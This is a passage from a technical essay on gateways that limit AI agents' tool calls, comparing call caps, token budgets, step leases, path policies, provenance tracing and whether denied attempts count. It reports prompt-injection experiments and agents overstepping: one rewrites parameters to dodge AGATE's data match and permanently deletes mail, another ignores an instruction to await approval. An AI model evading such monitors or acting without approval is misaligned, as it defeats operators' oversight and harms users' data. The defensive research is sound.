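The oversized result made the baseline agent use five times as many tokens as it did without an attack, while the controlled agent used only slightly more than usual. The reduction was similar with DeepSeek, from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. This is the best evidence in the experiment for counting something other than calls, because the attack can raise the cost with a single tool result. The fake errors raised the baseline's use by only about a fifth, so that test is weak evidence about agents that retry thousands of times.

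The recovery pool was essential, because a budget on its own stops the customer's task along with the attacker's waste. With the pool, the controlled agent using Qwen completed 58%, 64% and 55% of its tasks under the three attacks, across all attack strengths. Without it, the agent completed 21%, 23% and 31%.

Chen and colleagues didn't test a plain call cap or a plain token cap, so their experiment doesn't show that token budgets work better than call caps. Their design also limits the size of tool results and shortens the conversation between subtasks, so the budgets may account for only part of the savings. A token budget doesn't limit what a tool does, either. Running a tool uses no model tokens directly, so the design also caps each run at 400 tool calls and 100 model calls.

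### Permissions that lapse after use

When a task needs an action only once, the operator can withdraw the permission as soon as the agent has used it. An agent that has to send one status email could send email only during that step. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step lease and compares it with three policies under which permissions last until the task ends. One gives the agent every permission from the start, another gives it only the permissions the task will need, and the third adds each permission when the agent first needs it.

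One experiment gave a small model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated mail task with four steps: read a message, draft a reply, send it with approval and archive the original. In half the runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the approved email and contained an instruction to send another to an outside address. The agent tried to send it in all 12 of these runs. The second email went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with a step lease. The agent finished its legitimate task in every run, with or without the fake receipt.

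The test covers only one task, one model and one planted instruction. The three runs of each setup produced the same sequence of actions, so they amount to little more than one observation per policy. The step lease also relied on the researchers' list of which permission each step needed. A real system would have to work out those permissions itself, and a mistake could block legitimate work or leave a permission open.

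A session cap of one email would also have blocked the second email here. But if the planted instruction came before the approved email, the capped agent could send the attacker's email and then be unable to send the real one, while a lease would not yet allow any sending. The lease in this test checked only the type of action, not the address, so it would not have stopped the agent from following a planted instruction during the sending step.

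### The $1.6 million weekend

Companies that sell controls on AI spending often cite a much larger loss. In Zuplo's version, an agent kept retrying a $1.58 request over a weekend in early 2026 and ran up a $1.6 million bill. Zuplo presents this as a real incident and cites an article in SD Times, a software trade publication. Zuplo dates the article to March 2026 and attributes it to Derric Gilling.

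The SD Times article reads more like an illustration than a report. It describes "an enterprise" whose contract-review service costs $1.58 per document, and multiplies that by a thousand retries and a thousand contracts. It names no company and cites no bill or witness, then argues for gateways that track spending over a session. Fuze's *The $1.6M Weekend* (2026) tells the story in the first person, with 4,847 calls at $330 each. The total is almost the same, but the price per call is about 200 times higher. Without better evidence, the story is an anecdote from interested parties.

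Even taken at face value, the story supports limiting the total as well as the rate, but it doesn't show that dollars are a better unit than calls. A million runs between Friday evening and Monday morning, about 60 hours, is more than four a second. The mail agent's bucket would have allowed 36,010 of them, for about $57,000. Processing the thousand contracts once would have cost $1,580, so a total limit of $3,160 would have left plenty of room for legitimate retries. A session cap of 2,000 calls would have had the same effect, because every call cost the same.

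In a smaller case, Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Fortune (2026) that his agent spent about $1,000 in one weekend. He called it "pretty annoying".

### What the gateway can know in advance

Defenders of call caps reply that a gateway can always count calls but often can't tell what a call will cost or change until afterwards. *TokenCast* (2026) describes an agent's final token use as difficult to predict before the task ends, and updates its forecast as the agent works. Asking the agent for an estimate doesn't solve the problem, since *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents systematically underestimated their own token use. However, *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that call limits reduced the waste caused by malicious tools without detecting it.

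Consequences are harder to estimate than tokens, and a budget based on poor estimates can do harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated tasks of 20 actions each, in which a controller decided which actions to check before they ran. When it judged each action by its estimated chance of failure and its consequences, 7.02% of tasks included a seriously harmful action. They then added a running total of estimated risk and required extra checks once the total reached a limit. With the same amount of computing used for checks, the share rose to 11.82%, because the controller used up checks on low-risk actions late in the task. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each check works, and reaching the limit led to more checks instead of stopping the agent. The result is a reason for caution about budgets based on risk estimates, but not about a firm limit of 60 messages.

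The message budget has a milder form of the same problem, because a newsletter and the only copy of a contract each count as one message. An operator could give contracts a higher weight, but the gateway would then have to recognise them.

The reply only partly defends the call cap, because the harm bound also needs an advance estimate, h. When a tool takes a list of messages or a payment amount, the gateway can read the size of the action from the arguments, and a budget gives a tighter limit than a call cap. With a terminal, the gateway often can't work out either a command's weight or a useful value for h, so neither method can guarantee a limit on the harm.

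## The case for judging the whole sequence

Call caps and budgets both stop the agent when a running total gets too large, but some harms don't depend on a total. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential record from a database and then emails someone outside the company. The operator permits both calls because the agent needs them for its work, and two calls are far below any practical cap. Yet the email may contain the confidential record.

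Only a cap of zero could stop an agent from sending an email after it has read a confidential record. The gateway counts earlier emails, and that count is the same whether or not the agent has read the record. A content rule could refuse an email that contains a recognisable item such as a card number, but a summary of a confidential deal looks like ordinary text. The email is a violation because of the earlier read, so the rule has to consider the agent's path, which is the ordered list of its actions so far in the task.

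This is a sequence-level harm, one that arises from the combination, order or total of several calls and isn't visible in any one of them. A count can detect some sequence-level harms, such as three hundred wrong deletions, but it can't detect this one because the harm depends on the order of the calls. If the agent sends the email before reading the record, it makes the same two calls and leaks nothing.

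*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often operators want rules of this kind. In the files that instruct coding agents in 64 popular software projects, only 16% of the 1,361 rules concerned the order of events or the movement of data between them, such as running the tests before committing a change, but 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that checks on single tools can't secure chains of permitted ones.

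*Same Action, Different Justification* (2026) tests the point with pairs of runs that end in an identical call, which the earlier steps authorise in one run but not in the other. Three language models judged the calls from the tool, target and parameters alone. They succeeded where those details revealed the user's intent, but scored near zero where the answer depended on how authority had been delegated.

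### A rule that takes the path as input

For Kaptein and colleagues, a path is a list of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. A step may be a request to the language model, a tool call or a task handed to another agent. A policy is a function that the gateway evaluates before each new step. In slightly simplified notation, it is

π(A, P, x, S) → a number from 0 to 1.

A is the agent and its registered details, such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far. x is the proposed action with its input but not its output, which doesn't exist yet. S is a state shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out x would violate the policy. It is deterministic, so an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every decision.

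The shared state is for catching violations that span several agents. Suppose a bank has to keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help. The reply may include trading information that the advisory agent shouldn't hold alongside the deal data, even though each agent has stayed within its own permissions. To catch this, the gateway needs a record of both agents' actions.

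For the read-then-send example, the paper proposes a policy that needs only one number from the past, the highest sensitivity level of any data read so far. The policy returns that level divided by the top of the scale if x sends data outside, and 0 otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 4, an agent that has read a level-3 record scores 0.75 for any outside email, while one that has read only level-0 data scores 0. The gateway can keep a running summary of the highest sensitivity, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the path each time.

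The gateway combines the scores of k policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₖ).

It then lets the action through, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it and ends the task, depending on thresholds that the organisation sets. The combined score equals the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, but if all ten respond to the same fact about the path, the true probability may be close to 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block, and recommend logging a new policy's scores for a while before enforcing them.

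The individual scores aren't measured probabilities either. To calibrate them, an organisation would need many recorded paths labelled as violations or not, and not enough such records exist yet. The paper reports no experiments. It describes a product in development at Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with, but that product treats the scores as signs of severity, not as probabilities.

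### A call cap as a path policy

Access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the action's type is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't, so it ignores the path, the action's input and the shared state. A content rule uses the input but still ignores the path and the shared state. An agent allowed to read the database and send email therefore has the permissions it needs to leak a record.

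A call cap does use the path, but very little of it. For a limit of N calls in a window of W seconds, the policy for a new call to the tool is

π = 1 if P contains N or more calls to that tool in the last W seconds, and 0 otherwise.

The rate limit uses the tool's name and the times of its recent calls. It ignores the calls' arguments and results, and whatever the agent did between them. The paper's framework can express a session cap as it stands, but needs a small addition to express a rate limit because its steps don't include times.

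The paper has its own limit, "execution bounds", which scores an agent by the number of steps it has taken as a fraction of a set maximum. With a maximum of 200, an agent scores 0.5 after 100 steps. As with a session cap, waiting doesn't lower the score. However, the limit counts every step, including requests to the language model, so an operator can't use it to limit deletions more tightly than reads.

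It also makes the other policies stricter as the path gets longer. Suppose the organisation blocks any action with a combined score of 0.8 or more, and the agent tries to send an external email that scores 0.25 for sensitivity. After 20 of the 200 steps, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.33, and the email goes out. After 150 steps, it is 1 − 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.81, and the gateway blocks the same email.

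### Rules about order in practice

Google researchers have built and tested a system that enforces rules about sequences of tool calls. In Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues' *Sapien* (2026), a separate language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. This model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker can't influence it through an email or a web page. The system refuses any call that doesn't continue a sequence the policy permits. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme, the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then permits only a payment to Acme for an amount on that list.

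To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools drawn up for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks, four models) | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
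| Toolathlon (long tasks, one model) | 212 | 32% | 65% |

The difference is larger on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs, which a tool list has to permit. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On Toolathlon, their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted rate, but the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time. Most of the attacks that Sapien would have let through depended on the meaning of a text, such as interview notes altered to make a rejected candidate look strong.

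This is good evidence that a gateway can enforce detailed rules on long tasks without ruining the agent's work, but weaker evidence that checking the order of calls helps. Sapien's policies also restrict arguments, and the comparison doesn't include content rules that restrict them regardless of the sequence of calls, so some of the gain may come from the argument restrictions alone.

### Following the data with AGATE

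A gateway can also track where the data in a call came from, known as its provenance. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent that follows maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet address record. The value is really the server's secret key, and whoever controls the domain can read it. AGATE is a gateway that checks whether someone with authority has approved such a call and whether its data may go to that destination.

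When the agent reads a file, a web page or the output of a command, AGATE stores the source's location and fingerprints of 12-character pieces of its text. If a later call would send data across a boundary the operator has declared, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints. If it finds a match, it applies the rule for that source and destination. It makes this decision without a language model. The operator can let the agent copy a paragraph from one working file to another but forbid it to put the same paragraph in an outside email.

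The store holds at most 20,000 pieces, with no more than 512 from one reading of a source, and discards the oldest first. After about forty long documents, it starts discarding the first one's fingerprints. A confidential file stays protected only if the operator listed its location in advance.

AGATE treats an authorisation as something the agent uses up. When a person approves a call, the approval covers only that tool with exactly those arguments in that session. By default it lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. An operator can also authorise a kind of call beforehand, with limits on the number of uses, the amount per call and the total amount. Suppose the operator authorises five refunds of up to $100 each and $300 in all. After three refunds of $100, this authorisation doesn't cover a fourth, even though two uses remain. It also doesn't cover a refund whose amount the gateway can't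 read.

In AGATE, each authorisation in effect has its own call cap and budget. AGATE deducts from both before the call runs, so a refund that fails still counts as a use. Separate authorisations don't share a limit, so several small ones can add up to a large total. An approval counts only if the agent's own software recorded it, so a claim in a file that the user has agreed isn't enough.

AGATE also calls for fresh approval when an agent repeats an action that crosses a declared boundary on the same target, even with different content. This might not stop the runaway mail agent, because if the target is the message's identifier, each of the three hundred deletions has a different target and none is a repeat. A limit on the number of uses would stop the agent, but AGATE doesn't require a limited authorisation for a tool that the operator has broadly allowed.

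### What the AGATE tests found

The paper's 153 attack chains are attacks that agents either attempted or refused, mostly without AGATE running, so 153 is not the number of attacks that AGATE stopped. Of these chains, 76 come from incidents and earlier studies, 49 from tests of how an attack reaches the agent, and 28 from a search for kinds of attack that the collection lacked. Without AGATE, agents carried out attacks in 12 of 46 runs when the text described the attack openly, and in 23 of 52 when it used routine wording. The two groups used different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the difference.

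Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE in 63 scenarios with dummy tools, which recorded requests without sending money or deleting anything. Twelve of the scenarios involved business tools for tasks such as refunds, mailbox clean-ups and messages. The researchers ran these 12 on two agent programs: DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, and OpenCode, where it could only record them. The call that the attack aimed to trigger appeared in all 12 scenarios on OpenCode but in only two on DeepSeek Harness.

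An error in the setup makes this apparently large effect hard to interpret. In those rounds, the instruction that introduced the scenario's content reached the agents on OpenCode but not those on DeepSeek Harness. Some of the calls may be missing because the agents never received the attack.

Later rounds corrected this and varied how many tools the operator allowed on DeepSeek Harness. The table shows how often AGATE refused a call in the 12 business scenarios.

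| Tools allowed | Refusals for lack of authority | Refusals because of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 22 tools | 5 | 23 |
| Minimal list for each scenario | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

These are counts of refusals, not of attacks prevented, and one scenario can produce several refusals. But they show that when the operator allows many tools, protection depends mostly on tracing the data.

The tracing failed in a case much like the mail agent's. The task was to clean up a mailbox, with permanent deletion allowed only if the user had given a standing authorisation. An attacker had planted a false claim in the agent's memory file that the user had done so. AGATE blocked a call because the data in it matched a registered source. The agent then rewrote the parameters so that they no longer matched, and its request for permanent deletion reached the dummy tool.

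AGATE also refused calls during harmless work, eight in total across six of 11 file-processing scenarios. Five refusals blocked legitimate reuse of text, two resulted from a confusion between file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result or how much delay the checks added. The method can block legitimate work because summarising a file, like leaking it, can involve copying its text. It can also miss leaks because an attacker can avoid a match by paraphrasing or translating the text.

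### Labels that spread

Information-flow control avoids the problem of paraphrase by attaching a label to data and passing that label on to everything derived from the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how a result normally inherits the restrictions of all its inputs, and the agent may send it out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *APPA* (2026) adds a log of events to the labels, so that a tool's rules can also require that something has or hasn't already happened.

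The difficulty is that a language model mixes everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a gateway must currently assume that the model's output depends on every input, so all data eventually carries all labels. If the mail agent reads one confidential message in the morning, the gateway has to treat every later email as confidential, even one that arranges lunch. The policy Kaptein and colleagues propose for outside emails has the same problem, because the highest sensitivity level reached in a task never goes down.

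Gregory, Domico and colleagues' *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulation without language models to measure how far labels spread through groups of agents. Dividing the work among more agents and giving only a few the sensitive tools reduced the share of calls made under a sensitive label, but no arrangement eliminated unnecessary restrictions.

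Better tracing helps, though unevenly. *Sightline* (2026), which estimates which inputs influenced an output, removed half of the unnecessary labels in a test with one small model and had an episode miss rate of 3.9%. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its tracker with an earlier system, FIDES. In 140 scenarios where no data flowed from the source to the destination, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and the new tracker raised one. But in 14 other scenarios designed to confuse the trackers with several sources or overlapping topics, the new tracker raised a false alarm in all 14 and FIDES in nine.

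All these systems also need correct labels to begin with. If nobody has marked a customer file as confidential, an agent that has read only that file scores 0 for sending it out.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

A sequence rule works only if the gateway receives every relevant step. Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 recordings of coding agents, including some in which the agent broke a rule. When the forbidden action was inside a script that looked harmless, checks on tool calls almost never caught it, because the gateway received only the call that started the script. Their system enforces its rules in the operating system, where the script's actions are visible. It detected 77% of all violations, compared with 34–40% for the checks on tool calls, and slowed the computer's work by 1.9% to 8.4%. It still couldn't observe changes inside a remote service.

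A call cap also misses calls made through a script, but if the mail agent deletes some messages that way, the cap still limits the deletions that pass through the gateway. A rule that blocks emails after a confidential read can fail completely because of one missed call. If the agent reads the confidential record through a script, the gateway has no record of the read and lets every later email through, even though all the emails pass through it.

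### Harm that nobody foresaw

Someone also has to write the rules. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, which an organisation would fill in with its own thresholds and categories of data. That works for familiar patterns such as read-then-send. But Zheng and colleagues found that 95% of the rules spanning several events depended on details of the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests. Templates will therefore be of limited use unless a person or a system supplies those details.

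Sapien supplies them by having a model write the rules for each request, but a vague request produces a vague policy. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of "handle my inbox", for which Sapien would permit any action that fits the request. Its policies can also let a step repeat any number of times, and they don't restrict when calls happen. For the newsletter task, a natural policy would permit a search followed by unlimited deletions. If the policy defined "newsletter" too broadly, a runaway agent could delete five wrong messages a second while staying within the permitted sequence.

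Defenders of call caps reply that a count works even when nobody foresaw the harmful sequence. This reply is weak for Summer Yue's agent, one of the two runaway agents of 2026. She had told it not to act without approval, so she had foreseen the danger. A path policy that refused deletions without a recorded approval would have stopped the first deletion, provided the policy covered the terminal, whereas a cap would only have slowed the later ones. The reply is stronger for the other runaway, the accounting agent that kept trying to correct a corrupted record. Looking up a record, calling a tool to format it and trying again after an error are all normal steps in a normal order, so the obvious rule to stop the agent would count its attempts and limit them.

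The harm bound h(b + rt) holds for any sequence of calls, including those nobody anticipated. Suppose an agent leaks a customer database by emailing one record at a time, and nobody has labelled the records as confidential. The read-then-send policy would let every email through. A bucket of 10 emails with a refill of 10 a minute would limit the loss to 60 records in the first five minutes, as long as each email can carry only one record.

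## Should calls be counted before or after their content is checked?

The designer of a gateway with both content rules and a call cap must decide which calls count toward the cap. The simplest arrangement applies the content rules first and counts only the calls they allow. The cap then limits the damage from calls that the rules wrongly permit. Suppose the mail agent may delete only from the newsletter folder, but a faulty filter has moved some personal messages there. The content rule permits their deletion because it checks only the folder. The cap limits how many the agent can delete before the owner notices.

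A cap in this position is also affected by mistakes in the rules. Gateways often use the tool's name to choose both the rule and the counter for a call, so a wrongly classified tool can get both the wrong rule and the wrong limit. This could happen with a sample policy in Agent Wall's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of an open-source program that filters tool calls. One rule names three tools that run system commands, limits them to five calls a minute, and requires a person to approve each call. The last rule allows every tool that no other rule covers, subject only to an overall limit of 200 calls a minute. If the operator adds another tool that runs commands and forgets to list it, the agent can use it up to 200 times a minute without anyone's approval.

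The alternative is to count every attempt, including those that a content rule denies. The two options differ in which calls use up the limit, and the checks can run in either order. For example, a gateway could check the cap first and give the permit back if a content rule then denied the call, which would have the same effect as counting only allowed calls.

### A burst of 15 deletions

Suppose the cap is 10 deletions a minute and the mail agent attempts 15 within a few seconds. The content rule denies the first six because the messages are in the wrong folder, and permits the other nine, which are newsletters.

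| Attempts | Counting only allowed calls | Counting every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | the rule denies them | the rule denies them, but they use six permits |
| 7–10 | run | run and use the last four permits |
| 11–15 | run | the cap refuses them |
| Deletions that run | 9 | 4 |

If the gateway counts only allowed calls, one permit is left over and the cap never takes effect. If it counts every attempt, the agent can't make five deletions that the rule would have allowed.

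The result also depends on the order of the attempts. If the nine newsletters came first, all nine would run under both methods. If every attempt counted, the tenth attempt would use the last permit and the rule would deny it. The cap would then refuse five calls that the rule would have denied anyway. Counting every attempt reduces the number of calls that run only when denied calls come before permitted ones in the same window.

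The harm bound h(b + rt) holds under both methods, because every call that runs uses a permit. The choice affects how many times an agent can try to find a gap in the rules, and how much honest work a few mistakes can delay.

A stricter variant also counts calls that the cap itself refuses. With a sliding window of 10 calls a minute, an agent that exceeded the limit and then retried every five seconds would never get through, because the window would always contain at least 11 attempts. According to the documentation, Agent Wall records the time of each tool call, but it is unclear whether this includes refused calls.

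### Probing and honest retries

An agent that gets a denial may change the arguments and try again. If it is following a planted instruction, it might keep trying until a version gets past the content rule. Suppose one version in a hundred gets past and the agent tries five a second. If only allowed calls count toward the cap of 10 calls a minute, the agent can try 300 versions a minute and about three will run, so the cap doesn't slow it. If every attempt counts, it can try only 10 versions a minute, and about one will run every ten minutes.

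Limiting attempts separately for each tool works only if the agent keeps using the same tool. An agent that switches from a delete function to a terminal gets a new counter, so the limit has to cover all the agent's tools together.

Honest agents also have calls denied. The six wrong attempts in the example might all come from one mistake in a folder name, which the agent then corrects. Counting every attempt would delay five legitimate deletions by up to a minute. Under a session cap, the agent would lose the six permits for the rest of the session.

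An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction that makes the agent attempt calls the content rules are certain to deny, until it has no permits left for its real work.

The gateway can save an honest agent trouble by reporting which check refused a call. Waiting and retrying makes sense if the call exceeded the cap but is pointless if a content rule denied it. If the gateway checks the cap first, the agent may wait for a new permit and then have a content rule deny the call anyway.

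Some content checks also take a lot of computing or a person's time, which is a reason to count calls before checking them. Comparing a folder name takes almost no computing, but some gateways ask a language model or a person to judge a call. Agent Wall's gateway finds the rule that matches a call, checks that rule's cap, and only then allows the call or asks for approval. With the sample limit of five commands a minute, the person receives at most five approval requests a minute, even if the agent attempts hundreds of commands.

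Limiting attempts and completed calls separately avoids most of the conflict. An operator could allow the mail agent 10 completed deletions and 30 total attempts a minute. In the example, all nine newsletter deletions would go through. The agent that probes the rule could make 30 attempts a minute instead of 300, and would succeed about once every three minutes. That is more often than under a single limit of 10 attempts, but an honest agent could make 20 mistakes in a minute and still complete 10 deletions.

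### What existing gateways count

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, counts every attempt in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* explains that the gateway applies rate limits before Policy, which holds the content rules. A request that Policy denies therefore still counts toward the limit. With a cap of 10 a minute on the delete tool, the burst of 15 would result in four deletions.

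When several people share a limit, one person's denied requests can use it up and block the others. In one of AWS's examples, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute, and a single member could use all 100 on requests that Policy denies. AWS therefore also limits each user to 20 a minute. The gateway checks each user's limit before the group's and stops at the first refusal, so requests beyond a user's 20 should not count toward the group's 100.

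AWS also recommends a limit of zero for callers whom Policy would deny, so that the gateway refuses their requests before they use up anyone's allowance. This works for a user who isn't allowed to use a tool at all, but it doesn't work for the mail agent, which is allowed to delete messages from one folder but not another. AgentCore's limits can distinguish between callers, tools and models, but not between the arguments of two calls to the same tool.

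An operator could also set the limit to zero to stop a runaway agent. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns that changes can take up to 30 seconds to take effect. An uncapped mail agent that deletes five messages a second could delete another 150 in that time.

The same documentation advises operators not to rely on rate limits alone for security. By default, the gateway lets a request through if the rate-limiting service is unavailable or if the gateway can't determine which counter applies. A caller who matches none of the operator's entries is limited only by AWS's own quotas, unless the operator has added an entry for everyone else. Letting requests through keeps honest agents working during a fault, but it removes the limit on how much harm an agent can do. An operator who needs that limit should choose a gateway that refuses calls when its counter fails.

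AgentCore can also limit calls at the later stage. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) announced policies that depend on what an agent has already done in a session. Operators write them in the Dogwood language, which can express rate limits as well as rules about order. An operator could therefore set a loose limit on all requests and, inside Policy, a tighter one on deletions. Rivano's *Rate-limit a tool*, the documentation of another gateway, similarly recommends one limit to protect the gateway from floods before it reads a request, and separate limits in the policy to set a quota for each tool.

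*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a four-layer monitor that puts a call cap alongside its simplest content checks. The first denial ends the evaluation.

1. The first layer refuses any tool that the agent has called more than 100 times in the session. It also refuses very long arguments, protected file paths, text that looks like a password or key, and tools whose input format has changed since their first use.
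2. The second layer checks where the data in the call came from and whether an earlier denial may have influenced the call.
3. The third layer derives further restrictions from the tool's input format, such as a limit of 100 characters on comments and notes.
4. The fourth layer applies the operator's own rules, which can include tighter call budgets for particular tools.

The cap therefore comes before the operator's content rules, but in describing the first layer, Chinaei doesn't specify whether a call that a later layer denies counts toward the 100. If denied calls count, an agent that makes 100 of them loses the tool for the rest of the session.

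The monitor's treatment of denials could hurt an honest agent much more than losing a few permits would. When the monitor denies a call, it marks the next call as possibly influenced by the denial, and the second layer refuses calls with that mark. Chinaei acknowledges that this can block harmless calls. Taken literally, the published algorithm would treat that refusal as a new denial and mark the following call too. In the mail example, the six wrong attempts would block all nine newsletters. The paper's evaluation has three scenarios of only two or three calls each, so it tests neither the cap nor the effect on an agent that corrects its mistakes.

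### Frequency as part of a risk score

A gateway can also use the number of calls to decide how closely to examine the next one, without setting a fixed limit. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that does this with three stages of review. Fixed rules settle most calls, a language model reviews the unclear ones, and a second model investigates the hardest cases. The second model can read files and session history but can't change anything.

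A risk score helps decide which calls need more review. In the high-security setting, and without signs of planted instructions, the score is

0.40D + 0.25F + 0.15U.

D is the highest of the danger ratings for the tool, its target and the command. U rises as trust in the agent falls. F depends on the session so far. It is the higher of two ratings, one for recent high-risk actions and one for unusually frequent calls. By default, ten calls to one tool within five seconds give an F of 2.

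Suppose a deletion has a danger rating of 2 and the agent is fully trusted, so that U is 0. A single deletion scores 0.80, above the 0.50 threshold for medium risk. During a burst, the same deletion scores 1.30, above the 1.20 threshold for high risk. ClawSentry may then examine the deletion more closely but can still allow it. The harm bound doesn't apply, because there is no limit on the number of calls as long as each one passes its review.

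ClawSentry normally rates a plain read of an ordinary workspace file as low risk without calculating the score. An agent that read a thousand such files in a minute could therefore get a low rating for every one, even if the frequency rating would have been high. Wang and colleagues make an exception if there are signs of planted instructions or if "later evidence" invalidates the shortcut, but they don't say in their appendix whether a burst of reads counts as such evidence.

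The shortcut is reasonable for single reads, which rarely do damage, but reading many files can be the first step of a leak. The shortcut also makes classification errors more serious, because if ClawSentry misclassifies a harmful tool as an ordinary read, it skips both the danger ratings and the frequency rating.

To handle probing, ClawSentry records what each denied action would have done and to which target, then compares later calls with that record, even if the agent switches tools. It uses fixed rules to recognise exact repeats and sends uncertain matches between different tools to the investigating model. In the mail example, this should let the newsletter deletions through because they have a different target from the six denied calls, a difference that a counter of attempts can't detect.

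Wang and colleagues tested this memory on a sample of 60 cases in which an add-on package for a coding agent contained an attack. Excluding runs with technical faults, the attack succeeded in 7 of 55 cases (12.7%) with the memory and 11 of 57 (19.3%) without it, a difference of only four attacks. The agent also completed slightly fewer of its legitimate tasks with the memory (25.5% compared with 29.8%). No attack in the test was designed to get around ClawSentry, and the test did not measure what the frequency rating contributes.

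In another experiment, ClawSentry processed 8,310 events but made only 1,150 requests to its reviewing models, because the fixed rules settled most events. A burst could increase the share of events sent to the models, since the higher score can trigger reviews of many similar calls. A plain cap before the review would limit the number of these requests.

### In the agent, at the gateway or at the server

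An operator who puts the content rule and the counter in different places can accidentally decide which calls count. Suppose the gateway checks the folder and the mail server limits deletions to 10 a minute. The six denied deletions never reach the server, so it counts only the other nine and runs them all. To count denied attempts too, the operator needs a counter at the gateway or in the agent's own program.

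A counter in the agent's program can count attempted calls that never leave the program. A draft of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. If the user denies a call in the agent's program, neither the gateway nor the server records the attempt. A gateway in front of MCP servers also misses calls to tools built into the agent's program, such as a local terminal. ClawSentry addresses this with adapters for four coding agents, which hold each call until a separate gateway has decided on it.

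AWS argues against putting the controls in the agent's code, because each team would write them differently. The agent can't see rules set at the gateway or reason its way around them. AWS sells such a gateway, but the argument about consistency is sound. A session cap in Microsoft's toolkit, for example, has no effect unless the developer writes code to enforce it.

A cap at the server covers every route to the tool, including calls that bypass the gateway, as long as the server can tell who is calling. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes how this can fail when a server accepts an access token (a digital credential) without checking that it was issued for that server, then passes it on to the service behind it. Such calls can bypass rate limits that depend on the token's intended recipient. The protocol's authorisation rules forbid this practice.

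AgentCore has a related problem with identity. If an agent calls tools with a credential issued on behalf of its user, the calls count toward the user's limits. If it uses its own credential, those limits don't apply, and AWS advises operators to set a separate limit for the agent.

A server can meet MCP's rate-limit requirement by counting calls either before or after checking their content. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, states that the specification defines no binding security requirements. That is too strong, because the specification requires rate limits and bans passing credentials through.

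The July version also reduces the work of counting first. It puts the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can apply a separate cap to each tool before reading the arguments that a content rule needs. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) warns that developers must rewrite gateways that routed requests by the old session identifier.

A sensible setup for the mail agent would limit completed deletions at the mail server and set a looser limit on all attempts at the gateway. The server's limit would still hold if the agent found a way around the gateway, and the gateway's limit would slow an agent that was testing the content rules.

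### Testing the two methods

None of these designs comes with a test of which calls to count. A useful test would give the same agents the same tasks and content rules, and vary only whether the gateway counted allowed calls, every attempt, or both with separate limits. It would need three kinds of runs:

- ordinary tasks in which agents make and correct mistakes;
- runaway agents that repeat harmful calls;
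- attacks that change tactics after each denial.

Some of the content rules should contain deliberate errors, such as a misclassified tool, because a cap is most useful when the rules fail.

Comparing the methods at the same limit would be misleading, because counting every attempt is stricter and could look safer for that reason alone. In the burst of 15 deletions, a cap of 10 on all attempts let four through, and a cap of four on allowed calls would have done the same. The researchers would have to test each method at several limits, then compare the harm at settings where agents completed the same share of their honest tasks.

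The test would also need many more cases than ClawSentry's. Researchers would need nearly 500 independent cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference such as 12.7% versus 19.3% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same cases under every method could reduce that number.

Operators could answer part of the question more easily from their existing logs. They could measure how often an honest agent has calls denied shortly before it makes permitted ones, and how many permits those denials would have used. If the number is small, counting every attempt would barely restrict honest agents. Operators can't tell from the logs how agents would have behaved after different refusals, so they would still need live tests to measure the effect on probing.

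## Can a limit stop harmful bursts without stopping honest work?

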